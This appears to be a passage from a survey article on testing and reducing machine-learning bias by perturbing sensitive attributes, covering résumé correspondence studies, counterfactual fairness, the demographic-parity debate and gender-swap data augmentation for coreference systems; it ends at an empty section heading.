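# Debiasing machine learning models by invariance to sensitive attribute perturbations

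## How changing one attribute tests a model for bias

Debiasing by invariance is a way to find and reduce unfair treatment in machine learning models, the programs that learn from examples how to score job applications, rank patients by urgency or filter online comments. It deals with unfairness based on a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as gender, race, religion or age that should usually not affect a decision. To test a model, a researcher changes the sensitive attribute expressed in an input, and as little else as possible, then compares the model's outputs for the two versions. The change is called a perturbation, and the two versions form a matched pair. A model is invariant to a given set of perturbations if its output stays the same under them. To debias a model, the researcher trains it until its outputs for matched pairs agree.

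### Correspondence studies of employers

Social scientists used this test on employers before it was applied to models. In correspondence studies, which began in Britain around 1970, they send employers fictitious applications of comparable quality under different names and count the replies. Ordinary labor statistics can show that Black applicants get fewer jobs than others with the same recorded schooling and experience, but employers may have seen a difference that the survey missed. Some researchers had instead sent matched pairs of actors to interviews, but no two actors match completely, and the actors knew what the study was about. Randomly assigning names to written applications avoids both problems.

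Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They usually sent four résumés per ad, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one of each kind a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped any whose race people on the street in Chicago could not readily guess. Of the 4,870 résumés, 9.65% of those with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names got a callback. That difference of 3.2 percentage points is about what eight more years of work experience would have added. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, and the second increase could be due to chance.

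Two decades later, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) did this on a much larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, in pairs with one distinctively Black and one distinctively white name. Employers contacted about a quarter of the applicants with white names within 30 days, and the rate for Black names was 2.1 percentage points lower. The gap varied a lot between companies, and the fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

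### From employers to models

In both experiments, the applications for one job differed in work history and layout as well as in name, because an employer would notice the same résumé twice. Random assignment made these applications comparable only on average. Software can be tested more strictly. As Galhotra, Brun and Meliou point out in *Fairness Testing* (2017), a tester can run a program on a defendant's record, change only the defendant's race, and run it again to see whether the output changes for that defendant.

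*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) applies the correspondence design to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The study turns each of 2,484 anonymized résumés into twelve applications, one male and one female for each of six racial or ethnic groups, and has five models each estimate a salary for every application.

In practice, a perturbation rarely changes only the sensitive attribute. A name, for example, is a proxy for race, meaning a feature from which a reader can infer the sensitive attribute, but it carries other information too. An employer who sees "Latoya" may be reacting to a guess about social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this with birth records. If class explained the gap, then among names of the same race and sex, the ones that better-educated mothers choose should have received more callbacks. Instead,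 the correlation between mothers' education and callbacks was negative in all four groups, though never statistically significant. With at most nine names per group, this is weak evidence against the class explanation.

Names can be ambiguous, so Keita and colleagues add other cues, including pronouns, memberships and gender-typical descriptions ("decisive" for men, "empathetic" for women). These cues make the intended identity clearer, but the descriptions themselves could cause a difference in salary, so they needed a further experiment in which both versions shared the same descriptions.

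### Gaps and flips

Suppose a tester has $n$ matched pairs. Write $x_i$ for the original version of the $i$-th input, $x_i'$ for the perturbed version, and $f$ for the model's score. Let $y$ be the decision that follows from the score: 1 (accept) if the score reaches some threshold, and 0 (reject) otherwise. The signed counterfactual gap is the average change in the output:

$$G_{\text{signed}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_i') - f(x_i)\right]$$

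The absolute counterfactual gap drops the sign of each change before averaging:

$$G_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|f(x_i') - f(x_i)\right|$$

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the decision changes:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : y(x_i') \neq y(x_i)\,\}$$

All three measures have been used for years under various names. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, put the names of controversial public figures into online comments and computed the signed gap for a model that scores toxicity from 0 to 1. Some names raised the score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) applies the same formula to generated faces, changing one feature, such as hair color, and recording how a classifier's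 score for an attribute such as smiling changes. Galhotra and colleagues use the flip rate, which they call the causal discrimination score.

The choice between these measures matters more than it may seem. Take a model that screens ten résumés, first under name A and then under name B:

| | Accepted under B | Rejected under B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted under A | 4 | 2 |
| Rejected under A | 1 | 3 |

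The model accepts six of the ten résumés under name A and five under name B, so the signed gap (A minus B) in its decisions is 10 percentage points. Changing the name changes the decision for three résumés, two accepted only under A and one only under B, which gives a flip rate of 30%. The absolute gap is also 30 points, because it always equals the flip rate when the output is a yes or a no. Opposite changes cancel in the signed gap, so a model could reverse half of its decisions and still have a signed gap of zero.

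Among human employers too, the average gap can understate how often applicants are treated unequally. Employers favored the white names at 8.39% of the ads that Bertrand and Mullainathan answered, and the Black names at 3.48%. The difference is about 5 points, but employers treated the two groups unequally at about 12% of the ads. These cases are not all true flips, because the résumés differed in more than the name and some employers would have treated them unequally anyway. Kline and colleagues found a clearer case in gender, where men and women got the same number of contacts on average, but the gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points because some firms favored men and others favored women.

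The flip rate can miss bias too, since a score can move a long way without crossing the threshold. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, gave the language model Qwen3-32B short biographies and had it choose between "professor" and "nurse". Making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "nurse") by about half a unit, and the shift was highly consistent. Hardly any answers flipped, because the log-odds were typically many units from the threshold. Such a shift would still affect an employer's ranking of candidates by score, but it would rarely change a yes-or-no decision.

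### Paired tests and group tests

Most statistical work on fairness uses a different test, which compares groups of different people without changing anyone's attributes. One common criterion, demographic parity, requires the model to accept the same share of each group. Another, equalized odds, requires equal acceptance rates across groups among people who actually qualify, and also among those who don't.

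A model can pass a group test and still fail a paired one. Suppose a lender has ten green and ten purple applicants (a setup Galhotra and colleagues use), and half of each group has savings above $10,000. The lender's model approves only green applicants above that amount and purple applicants below it. It approves five from each group, which satisfies demographic parity. If savings are unrelated to repayment among these twenty people, it also satisfies equalized odds. Yet changing any applicant's color, with savings unchanged, reverses the model's decision.

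Suppose the model now ignores color and approves anyone with savings above $10,000. Eight of the ten green applicants and four of the ten purple ones have more than that. Changing an applicant's color never changes the decision, so the model passes the paired test. But it approves 80% of green applicants and 40% of purple ones, so it fails demographic parity by 40 percentage points. The paired test misses this gap because savings act as a proxy for color, and changing only the color leaves savings the same.

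Galhotra and colleagues prove that the second kind of mismatch cannot arise if the tester runs the model on every possible input. Each applicant then has a twin in the other group, so the groups' results can differ only if some decisions flip. The guarantee does not hold for real applicants, whose savings, neighborhoods and schools vary with race.

One decision tree, designed to avoid gender discrimination, used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The shares of men and women it predicted to earn that much differed by 0.52 percentage points, but changing the gender flipped 11.27% of its decisions. The test cases were randomly generated people, some of them surely implausible, so 11.27% is not an estimate of how often the model would mistreat a real person. The flips do show that training equalized the averages but left the model's decisions dependent on gender.

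Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, report a similar contrast for a language model working from hospital records. They had Google's Gemini-3-Flash assign one of five urgency levels to emergency patients, and built 9,346 matched pairs by swapping each patient's gender and first name. The shares of women and men in the two most urgent levels differed by only 2.1 percentage points, within the 5 points the researchers set in advance as acceptable, but the assigned level changed in 11.7% of pairs. Part of this contrast arises because a move from level 3 to level 4 counts as a change but does not affect the shares in the two most urgent levels.

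### How many flips count as bias

A language model's answers can also change for reasons unrelated to gender. Young and Matthews ran 500 of their cases twice with identical wording, and 0.4% of the answers changed, so random variation explains very little of the 11.7%.

A model may change its answer after a gender swap simply because the wording changed. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1%. These rates are too close to show that the model was sensitive to gender in particular. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing every perturbation with a paraphrase that alters the same share of the words, because heavier paraphrasing changes more answers.

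Rerunning identical prompts is not an adequate substitute for comparing against paraphrases. In a second data set, where either the patient's gender or the writing style was altered, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the model's random variation, but 12 of those 14 disappeared in the comparison with paraphrases. This comparison is strict because the data set has only 100 patient descriptions and a paraphrase may itself slightly change the medical meaning. An effect that fails it may be real but too small to detect.

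The direction of the flips is better evidence of gender bias than the 11.7% figure, although it concerns far fewer decisions. In the emergency cases, flips that rated the woman as less urgent outnumbered the reverse by 1.34 to 1 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.52). A general sensitivity to wording would not obviously make flips go against women more often than men.

### The assumption behind every paired test

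A changed output counts as bias only if both versions of the input should get the same output. This is often clearly the case, as with the same résumé under two names, but not always. Prabhakaran and colleagues give the example of "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi", which a sentiment model should score very differently. Young and Matthews left 22 patients out of their pairs because the complaint, such as a pregnancy or a prostate problem, made no sense for the other sex. A matched pair whose two versions should get different outputs is called an asymmetric counterfactual, and a model trained to give both the same output will get at least one of them wrong.

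The formulas only measure whether an output changed, so whoever assembles the pairs must judge beforehand whether it should. They must also decide what to hold fixed. Swapping the gender on a résumé keeps the same schools and jobs, although a person who had lived as the other gender might have had different ones. Causal definitions of fairness try to account for those effects.

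## From similar treatment to counterfactual fairness, 2011 to 2024

Before there were causal definitions of fairness, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed in *Fairness Through Awareness* that people who are similar for the task at hand should get similar results. This requirement, called individual fairness, covers matched pairs as an extreme case, since two applications that differ only in a name have no relevant difference. It also limits how differently a model may treat people who differ a little.

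### A limit set by similarity

Let $d(x, y)$ be the distance between two people, from 0 if they are equivalent for the task to 1 if they are entirely different. The model $M$ may use chance, so it gives each person a probability for every possible outcome. Let $D$ be the distance between two people's sets of probabilities. The model is individually fair if, for every two people,

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

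In a yes-or-no decision, one natural choice for $D$ is the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and the bank gives one of them a 70% chance of approval, the other must get between 60% and 80%. The model must randomize its decisions because a fixed cutoff would always approve one applicant and always reject a nearly identical one, which the condition forbids.

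A bank could meet the condition by giving everyone the same chance of a loan, but that would be useless for lending. Dwork and colleagues therefore assign each possible decision a loss, a number for how bad it is, and look for the model with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the condition. This search is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently.

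The hard part is choosing the distance, which measures how similar two people are. Suppose two college applicants have the same SAT score, but one went to a much poorer school. Before anyone can check the model, someone has to decide whether the two are equally qualified or whether attending the poorer school should count for another 50 points. The choice of distance also largely determines how groups are treated. Dwork and colleagues prove that individual fairness guarantees two groups similar acceptance rates only if the distance places the groups as a whole close together.

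They hoped that a regulator or a civil rights organization would propose the distance and that the public would debate it, but they called access to it "one of the most challenging aspects of our framework". Their nearest example, a project that helps cardiologists find similar patients, did not yet supply a usable distance. Having people judge a sample of pairs is not enough, because, as *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out, no method based on samples can guarantee the condition for every pair. Researchers began to learn such distances from data and train against them only around 2019.

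### Three steps to a counterfactual

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call a prediction counterfactually fair if it would be the same for that person in an imagined world where their sensitive attribute was different. This avoids having to compare two different people.

To work out what the imagined world would be like, they need a causal model. It contains the observed variables, which are the sensitive attribute $A$ and the other recorded features $X$. It also contains background factors $U$, which nobody has recorded and which none of the observed variables influence. Equations then compute each observed variable from its causes. Given such a model, the comparison takes three steps:

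1. Infer the person's background factors $U$ from the recorded values $X = x$ and $A = a$.
2. Change $A$ from $a$ to $a'$, and leave $U$ as inferred.
3. Recompute every feature that depends on $A$, and then the prediction.

Write $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ for the prediction that comes out of the third step, and $\hat{Y}_{a}$ for the prediction with the attribute left as it is. The model is counterfactually fair if, for every person, every prediction $y$ and every alternative value $a'$,

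$$P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a)$$

The person's real data appear on both sides of the formula because they are the evidence about $U$. This evidence usually narrows $U$ down without determining it exactly, so the formula compares probabilities.

Take a test that costs members of one group five points:

$$X = U - 5A$$

Here $A$ is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else, and $U$ is the score a person would get without the penalty. For someone with $A = 1$ who scores 70, the first step gives $U = 75$, the second sets $A$ to 0, and the third gives a new score of 75.

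Now take a model that predicts from the score alone. If a tester flips the $A$ column in the person's record and leaves the 70 as it is, the prediction stays the same, because the model does not use that column. Its flip rate is zero. But had the person belonged to the other group, the score would have been 75 and the prediction higher, so the model is not counterfactually fair. A model that adds the five points back does the reverse:

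| Model predicts from | Prediction now | After flipping the $A$ column | In the imagined life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $X$ | 70 | 70 | 75 |
| $X + 5A$ | 75 | 70 | 75 |

Flipping the column shows how the model uses the record it is given, and requires no theory of where the record came from. However, it can't reveal that the 70 is itself a result of unequal treatment. The three steps can reveal this, but only if the equation is right, because they use it to estimate what the record would have been had the person's sensitive attribute been different.

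Kusner and colleagues describe a case in car insurance where leaving race out of a model makes it unfair. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer that sets prices by color alone overcharges them. If the relationships are linear, a regression on both color and race isolates aggressiveness, and its predictions are counterfactually fair. Like the $X + 5A$ model, this regression needs the sensitive attribute to remove that attribute's effect.

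Whether a college should add the five points depends on why the group lost them. If the test has badly worded questions, adding the points corrects a measurement error. If members of the group went to worse schools and learned less, the adjusted score describes what they would have known in a fairer world, and some of them may struggle in a course that assumes this knowledge. Silva, who coauthored the 2017 paper, concedes in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that admitting such students may not help them under current conditions. Silva proposes that institutions bear more of the burden when students fail, for example through public funds or quick transfers to a program that suits the student better, but this is a policy question that a causal model can't decide.

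### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried their definition on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They wanted to predict a student's first-year average grade from race, sex, earlier grades and the score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They believed that race and sex affect both the earlier grades and the LSAT score, so a predictor that met their definition could not use those grades or that score directly.

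They built two counterfactually fair predictors. The first assumes that each student has a hidden amount of knowledge, unrelated to race and sex, that raises earlier grades, LSAT score and first-year grades. The researchers estimated this amount for each student and used it alone to make predictions. The second makes a stronger assumption, that a student's LSAT score and earlier grades are each the sum of an effect of race and sex and a personal remainder. They subtracted the part that race and sex predict and used the remainders to make predictions, much as one recovers $U$ in the test-score example.

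Fairness reduced accuracy somewhat. The root-mean-square error (a measure of typical error size) was 0.873 with all the features. It rose to 0.894 without race and sex, to 0.918 with only the remainders, and to 0.929 with only the estimated knowledge, about 6% higher than with all the features.

To check the two ordinary predictors for fairness, the researchers fitted the model that treats knowledge as a hidden variable to the data and used it to simulate students with a different race or sex. The predictions shifted when race changed, though less for the predictor that left out race and sex. Changing only sex barely affected the predictions, because sex had almost no effect on grades or LSAT scores in the fitted model.

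This check assumes that the causal model is correct, so it shows only that the ordinary predictors would be unfair if grades and scores arose as the model describes. Kusner and colleagues defend the procedure as normal for causal methods in machine learning and treat validating the model as a separate task. But they write that the equations in such a model are "in general unfalsifiable", even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data.

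### The dispute over demographic parity

The causal part of counterfactual fairness is hard to check, and Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that it adds very little. They present two theorems. One is that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, provided the background factors are unrelated to the sensitive attribute. The other is that a trivial change can make any predictor that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair.

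They also reran the law-school task and added a much simpler method. It takes an ordinary prediction, measures how far it is above or below the average for the student's own group, and moves it to the same relative position in the whole population. They then tested whether predictions differed between four groups defined by race and sex. In the table, a p-value near zero means the predictions almost certainly differed.

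| Predictor | Error | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All features | 0.881 | below 0.001 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.933 | below 0.001 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.936 | 0.951 |
| Remainders | 0.908 | below 0.001 |
| Rescaling within groups | 0.919 | 0.983 |

The simple rescaling was more accurate than the predictor based on knowledge, and both passed the parity test. The predictor based on remainders failed it, although Kusner and colleagues had presented it as counterfactually fair. Silva replies that such a failure comes from a wrong causal model, not from the definition. That seems right, but it also means the parity test can reveal errors in the causal model, since predictions from supposedly neutral background factors should not differ between groups if the model is correct.

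The theorem that leads from demographic parity back to counterfactual fairness is much weaker than it sounds. To prove it, Rosenblatt and Witter define the predictor's own output as the background factor. Computing a counterfactual leaves background factors unchanged, so the prediction can't change. They acknowledge that the proof works only because they are free to choose the causal model, and that the result fails if the model is fixed. Silva objects that a causal model is a claim about the world, and that labeling the predictor's output a fixed trait of a person does not make it one.

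Silva proves the point with normally distributed scores, and the test-score example can illustrate the proof. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, and the average is 70 where $A = 1$ and 75 where $A = 0$. The adjusted score $X + 5A$ then has the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on how the score each person would have with $A = 1$ relates to the score the same person would have with $A = 0$.

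If everyone in the first group loses exactly five points, a member who scored 80 would have scored 85 in the other group, and the adjusted score is 85 either way. If the penalty instead varies from person to person, so that a person's scores in the two groups have a correlation of only 0.5, that member would have scored 80 on average in the other group, with a standard deviation of almost 9 points, and the adjusted score would usually be different. Both versions produce the same data, and no experiment can distinguish them because nobody can be observed as a member of both groups.

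Silva accepts the other theorem for the basic case but not in general, because a counterfactually fair model can still use a variable that is linked to the sensitive attribute but not caused by it. One example is a mother's race, which is a cause of her child's race. Kusner and colleagues suggest that the mother's race should normally be treated as a sensitive attribute too in such a case.

Rosenblatt and Witter's own results also count against calling counterfactual fairness "basically" demographic parity. They drew 40 Black men at random from the law-school data and ranked them by predicted grade. The rescaling kept the ordinary model's order, while the predictor based on knowledge changed it greatly. Two predictors can therefore both satisfy demographic parity and still rank applicants differently.

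### Matching group tests to sources of bias

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, argue that the group fairness test that matches counterfactual fairness depends on how bias entered the data.

Suppose a court wants to predict who will commit another crime, but its data include only the crimes that police reported and prosecutors pursued. Race affects whether a crime enters the record, but not whether the person commits it. A counterfactually fair predictor relies on the features that race does not affect, which are equally common in both racial groups, so it flags the same share of each group. This is demographic parity.

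In medical data, the bias may come from who gets tested. If sick people and richer people are both more likely to have lab work done, then wealth and disease become linked among the patients in the data, even if they are unrelated in the population. In this case, counterfactual fairness matches equalized odds. If a bank has data only on its own customers, who became customers partly because of their finances and partly because of their group, counterfactual fairness matches calibration, which requires that among people with the same prediction, the same share of each group repays.

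Fairness need not reduce accuracy on unbiased data in these settings. Anthis and Veitch prove that when bias comes from who ends up in the data, the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor is also the most accurate predictor of any kind on unbiased data. In the medical case, the proof also requires the disease to be equally common in the biased and unbiased data. They do not prove this for mislabeled outcomes, such as the unrecorded crimes.

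They tested this on census income data, adding an artificial sensitive attribute and each of the three biases separately. With mislabeled outcomes, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 82.8% on the biased data to 80.3% on the unbiased data, while the counterfactually fair model's rose from 77.0% to 82.0%. This was the fair model's largest gain over the ordinary one, and it came in a setting the proof doesn't cover. With bias in who got tested, the fair model was 86.6% accurate on the unbiased data, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary model. With the bank's kind of bias, the two were practically equal. In all three settings, the fair model came very close to passing the group test that matched the bias and clearly failed the other two.

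Since the researchers inserted the biases themselves, the experiment checks their mathematics but can't show that real data are biased in these ways. Their results also require that, once the sensitive attribute is known, all the information useful for prediction is in features the attribute does not affect. The test-score example doesn't meet this condition, because the penalty affects every score in the group, yet the score is still the best evidence of ability. A lender or college has to know a good deal about its data before using these results.

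### Can anyone switch a person's race?

All these results assume that "the same person with a different race" means something definite. Anthis and Veitch doubt that it always does. They describe Bob, a Black defendant whose file covers where he has lived, his jobs and his arrests, and ask what it would mean for Bob to be white. Perhaps his parents would have been white, or his grandparents. It is unclear whether he would have grown up in the same neighborhood or gone to the same school. They leave these questions open, but the answers determine most of what his file would contain.

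Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, makes the deeper objection that treating race as something one can switch while all else stays equal mistakes the signals of race for race itself. On the view most academics profess, racial categories come from a history of slavery, segregation and immigration law, and from institutions that still give them meaning. Skin color or a name only signals the category. If that signal changes how people interpret everything else about a person, then two files that differ only in race are not otherwise identical in any sense that matters. The résumé experiment in Boston and Chicago gives this some support, because better credentials helped applicants with white names much more than applicants with Black names.

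*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) applies the argument to causal models. Its main case is graduate admissions in the 1970s at Berkeley, which accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

Counterfactual fairness in its original form would count the overall gap as unfair. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that in this case this definition implies demographic parity if there is no confounding (no hidden common causes that distort the comparison). For such cases, Kusner and colleagues let the modeler declare some causal routes acceptable, such as the one from sex through choice of department to admission, and require fairness only along the others.

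Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to drawing separate causal paths from sex at all. A causal diagram with an arrow from sex to department assumes that one could remove this arrow without changing what sex means or any of its other effects. They compare this to a diagram that shows "Catholic" as a cause of going to Sunday Mass. Its logic would allow all Catholics to attend synagogue on Saturdays instead while "Catholic" meant the same as before, but Mass is part of what makes the religion what it is. In their view, the pattern of men going into mathematics and women into other fields is likewise part of what sex means as a social category, so one can't subtract it to find the effect of sex on its own.

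Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They treat "changing race" as shorthand for a bundle of more specific changes, each possible on its own even if nobody could make them all at once. Silva adds that a complicated concept can still have aspects that act as causes. These replies show that some causal claims about race remain meaningful despite the objection. But someone still has to specify which changes are in the bundle, and a diagram with a single box for race hides that choice. This seems a serious problem for definitions based on imagining a different life, since different bundles can lead to different verdicts on the same prediction.

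### What an edited text can show

Researchers often try to avoid this difficulty by studying only how people perceive race. They change what an employer or prosecutor believes about a person's race, for instance through a name, and leave the person unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that the same difficulty then arises for perceived race.

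Hu and Kohler-Hausmann consider a study of whether prosecutors charge Black suspects more often. Perceiving someone as Black may include beliefs about that person's income or criminal record. If so, a study that holds income and record fixed removes part of the perception it was meant to measure. The principle that people with equal records deserve equal treatment may be a good reason to do this, but it is a moral reason. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state it openly, though they do not oppose experiments on discrimination as such.

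A tester can make a narrower claim about a model that reads text. Replacing one name with another is a definite change, and a model, unlike a prosecutor, can process the same file under both names. The tester needs no theory of race to show that a score fell when the name changed. Researchers have used word-swap definitions of fairness based on such comparisons for text classifiers since 2018.

This reply considerably limits what the test can show, however. The result is about a name, and extending it to race requires an argument about what the name conveys. The tester also has to choose which words to swap. Changing only the name reflects a narrower idea of race than also changing the clubs, the neighborhood and the dialect, and the two tests may give different results for the same model. If the new name changes how the model weighs the rest of the résumé, the comparison includes that effect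 without isolating it.

As in every paired test, whether the two outputs should be equal is a separate moral judgment. The rest of the record is also unchanged, so a model that ignores names completely may still reject an applicant because of the five points that the test took off their score.

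## Adding swapped copies to the training data, 2018 to 2022

In the spring of 2018, three research groups tested language software on thousands of sentences that differed only in a name, a pronoun or a word like "mother". One of these groups, and a fourth a few months later, also tried to remove bias by adding swapped copies of sentences to the software's training data.

### Word swaps in 219 sentiment systems

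In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) built the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of 8,640 short sentences made from eleven templates, such as "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]". They filled in the person with a phrase like "my mom" or "my dad", or with a first name common among African Americans or European Americans. They ran the sentences through 219 systems that 50 teams had entered in a contest. Each system scored a text from 0 to 1 for either anger, fear, joy, sadness or overall positivity. The teams learned what these sentences were for only after the contest.

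About 75% to 86% of the systems gave consistently higher scores to one gender, and 76% to 92% to one race, depending on the quality scored. Most systems scored sentences with African American names higher for anger, fear and sadness, and those with European American names higher for joy and positivity. The differences were small, averaging no more than 0.03 in the systems with a consistent gender bias, though a single swap could change a score by up to 0.34.

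The statistical test behind these percentages detects only a signed counterfactual gap, so it misses increases and decreases that cancel out. For anger, the scores of systems that passed the gender test changed by about 0.04 per swap, with increases and decreases roughly balanced. The scores of systems that failed changed by only 0.01 to 0.02. Kiritchenko and Mohammad note that most of the systems that passed were also poor at scoring real tweets. Gendered words seem to have affected these systems' scores erratically, so passing the test is little evidence of fairness.

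### Pronouns and occupations

The other two groups studied coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person. For *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues wrote 720 sentences about 60 occupations, which they called Winogender schemas. In one, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger even though "she knew it was too late". The pronoun refers to the paramedic whether it is "she" or "he". When the researchers asked crowdworkers who each pronoun referred to, the majority answer matched the intended one in all but two of the 720 sentences, both of which used "they".

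Changing "he" to "she" changed the answer in 68% of matched pairs for a system built on handwritten rules, 28% for an older statistical system and 13% for a neural network. The answers also exaggerated real gender differences between occupations. Women made up 38.5% of American managers but about 5% of the gendered mentions of "manager" in a collection of web news that such systems use as a reference. None of the three systems matched a female pronoun to "manager".

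Rudinger and colleagues warn that their sentences can reveal bias but can't prove that a system has none. *WinoPron* (2024) criticized the set for treating different forms of a pronoun, such as "he" and "him", as equivalent, although systems handle some forms less well than others.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built a similar set, WinoBias, with 3,160 sentences. Each mentions two of 40 occupations and has a pronoun that refers to one of them. The researchers compared F1 scores on sentences where the right answer fits a stereotype (a female nurse) and sentences where it goes against one (a male nurse). F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both wrong links and missed ones. The three systems they tested scored 21.1 points higher on average when the answer fit the stereotype.

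### How augmentation works

Some of this bias came from the training text. In the standard collection that Zhao and colleagues examined, over 80% of the people referred to by a gendered pronoun were male, and mentions of men were more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. A system trained on such text can use gender as a clue to who the doctor is.

Zhao and colleagues removed the clue by adding a copy of the text with the genders reversed. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) independently developed the same idea in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* and named it counterfactual data augmentation. For example, the swapped copy of "The doctor said her car broke down, so a nurse drove her home" is "The doctor said his car broke down, so a nurse drove him home."

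1. Find the gendered words, which here are the two uses of "her". "Doctor" and "nurse" stay as they are, because the aim is to break their link with gender.
2. Look up the partner of each word in a list of pairs such as he/she and king/queen.
3. Fix the grammar. The first "her" is possessive and becomes "his", while the second is an object and becomes "him". The program tells them apart by their part of speech. The copy reads "The doctor said his car broke down, so a nurse drove him home."
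4. Keep the label. In the original, the label groups "the doctor" with both uses of "her". In the copy, it groups "the doctor" with "his" and "him".
5. Train the model on both versions.

If $D$ is the set of training examples, each with an input $x$ and a label $y$, and $c$ is the swap, then the new training set is

$$D' = D \cup \{(c(x),\, y) : (x, y) \in D\}$$

In $D'$, doctors are male and female equally often, so gender no longer helps the model find the right answer. But training doesn't compare the model's outputs for an example and its swapped copy or require them to match. Researchers who later penalized toxicity classifiers when a swap changed their outputs used augmentation as a baseline.

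### Before and after

Zhao and colleagues retrained two of their systems and tested them on held-out WinoBias sentences. Some of these sentences require world knowledge, while others can be resolved from grammar alone. The table gives F1 scores for sentences where the answer fits the stereotype and for sentences where it goes against it.

| System and sentence type | Before: fits / against | Gap | After: fits / against | Gap |
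| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural, world knowledge | 74.9 / 47.7 | 27.2 | 62.4 / 60.3 | 2.1 |
| Neural, grammar | 88.6 / 77.3 | 11.3 | 78.4 / 78.0 | 0.4 |
| Statistical, world knowledge | 62.9 / 58.3 | 4.6 | 62.2 / 60.6 | 1.7 |
| Statistical, grammar | 68.5 / 57.8 | 10.7 | 70.0 / 69.5 | 0.6 |

None of the remaining gaps was statistically significant, and F1 on ordinary text fell by less than one point. WinoBias sentences differ considerably from the training text, so the gain carried over to a new kind of sentence, though the pronouns were the same. The neural system did not improve on these sentences overall. It averaged 61.3 both before and after on those that need world knowledge, because it lost about as much on stereotypical answers as it gained on the others.

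Swapping was one of three treatments behind these results. The researchers also replaced names with placeholders and removed gender bias from external resources the systems used. For the neural system, these were word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. On a separate set of development sentences requiring world knowledge, placeholders reduced the neural system's gap from 26.6 points to 21.3. Adding swapped copies reduced it to 5.9, adding debiased embeddings instead reduced it to 7.9, and adding both reduced it to 1.1. For the statistical system, swapped copies only reduced the gap from 9.1 to 7.7, while balancing an external list of how often each noun is male or female reduced it to 0.2. Augmentation evidently does little about bias that comes from outside a system's training examples.

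The bias also mattered much less on ordinary text. When Zhao and colleagues reversed all the genders in such text, the F1 score of the neural system trained without swapped copies fell only from 66.4 to 65.9, apparently because most passages contain enough clues besides gender.

Lu and colleagues measured bias from the systems' internal scores. They took sentences such as "The [occupation] ran because he was late", changed "he" to "she", computed the signed counterfactual gap for each of about 60 occupations, and averaged the absolute values. Augmentation reduced this average from 3.00 to 1.03 for the neural system that Zhao and colleagues had also used, and from 2.95 to 0.93 for another. It barely changed the accuracy of either system.

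They also trained a small language model, which predicts the next word of a text. Its bias grew during training as its predictions improved, and augmentation limited that growth. The final bias was 0.054 without augmentation and 0.029 with it. A cruder version, which swapped every gendered word regardless of context, reduced it to 0.008, but the bias test used the same swap, so a very low figure was expected.

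Combining debiasing methods sometimes backfired. When the researchers augmented the second coreference system's training data and also debiased its embeddings after training, the system began to favor women, with an average gap of 2.03.

### Where word lists fail

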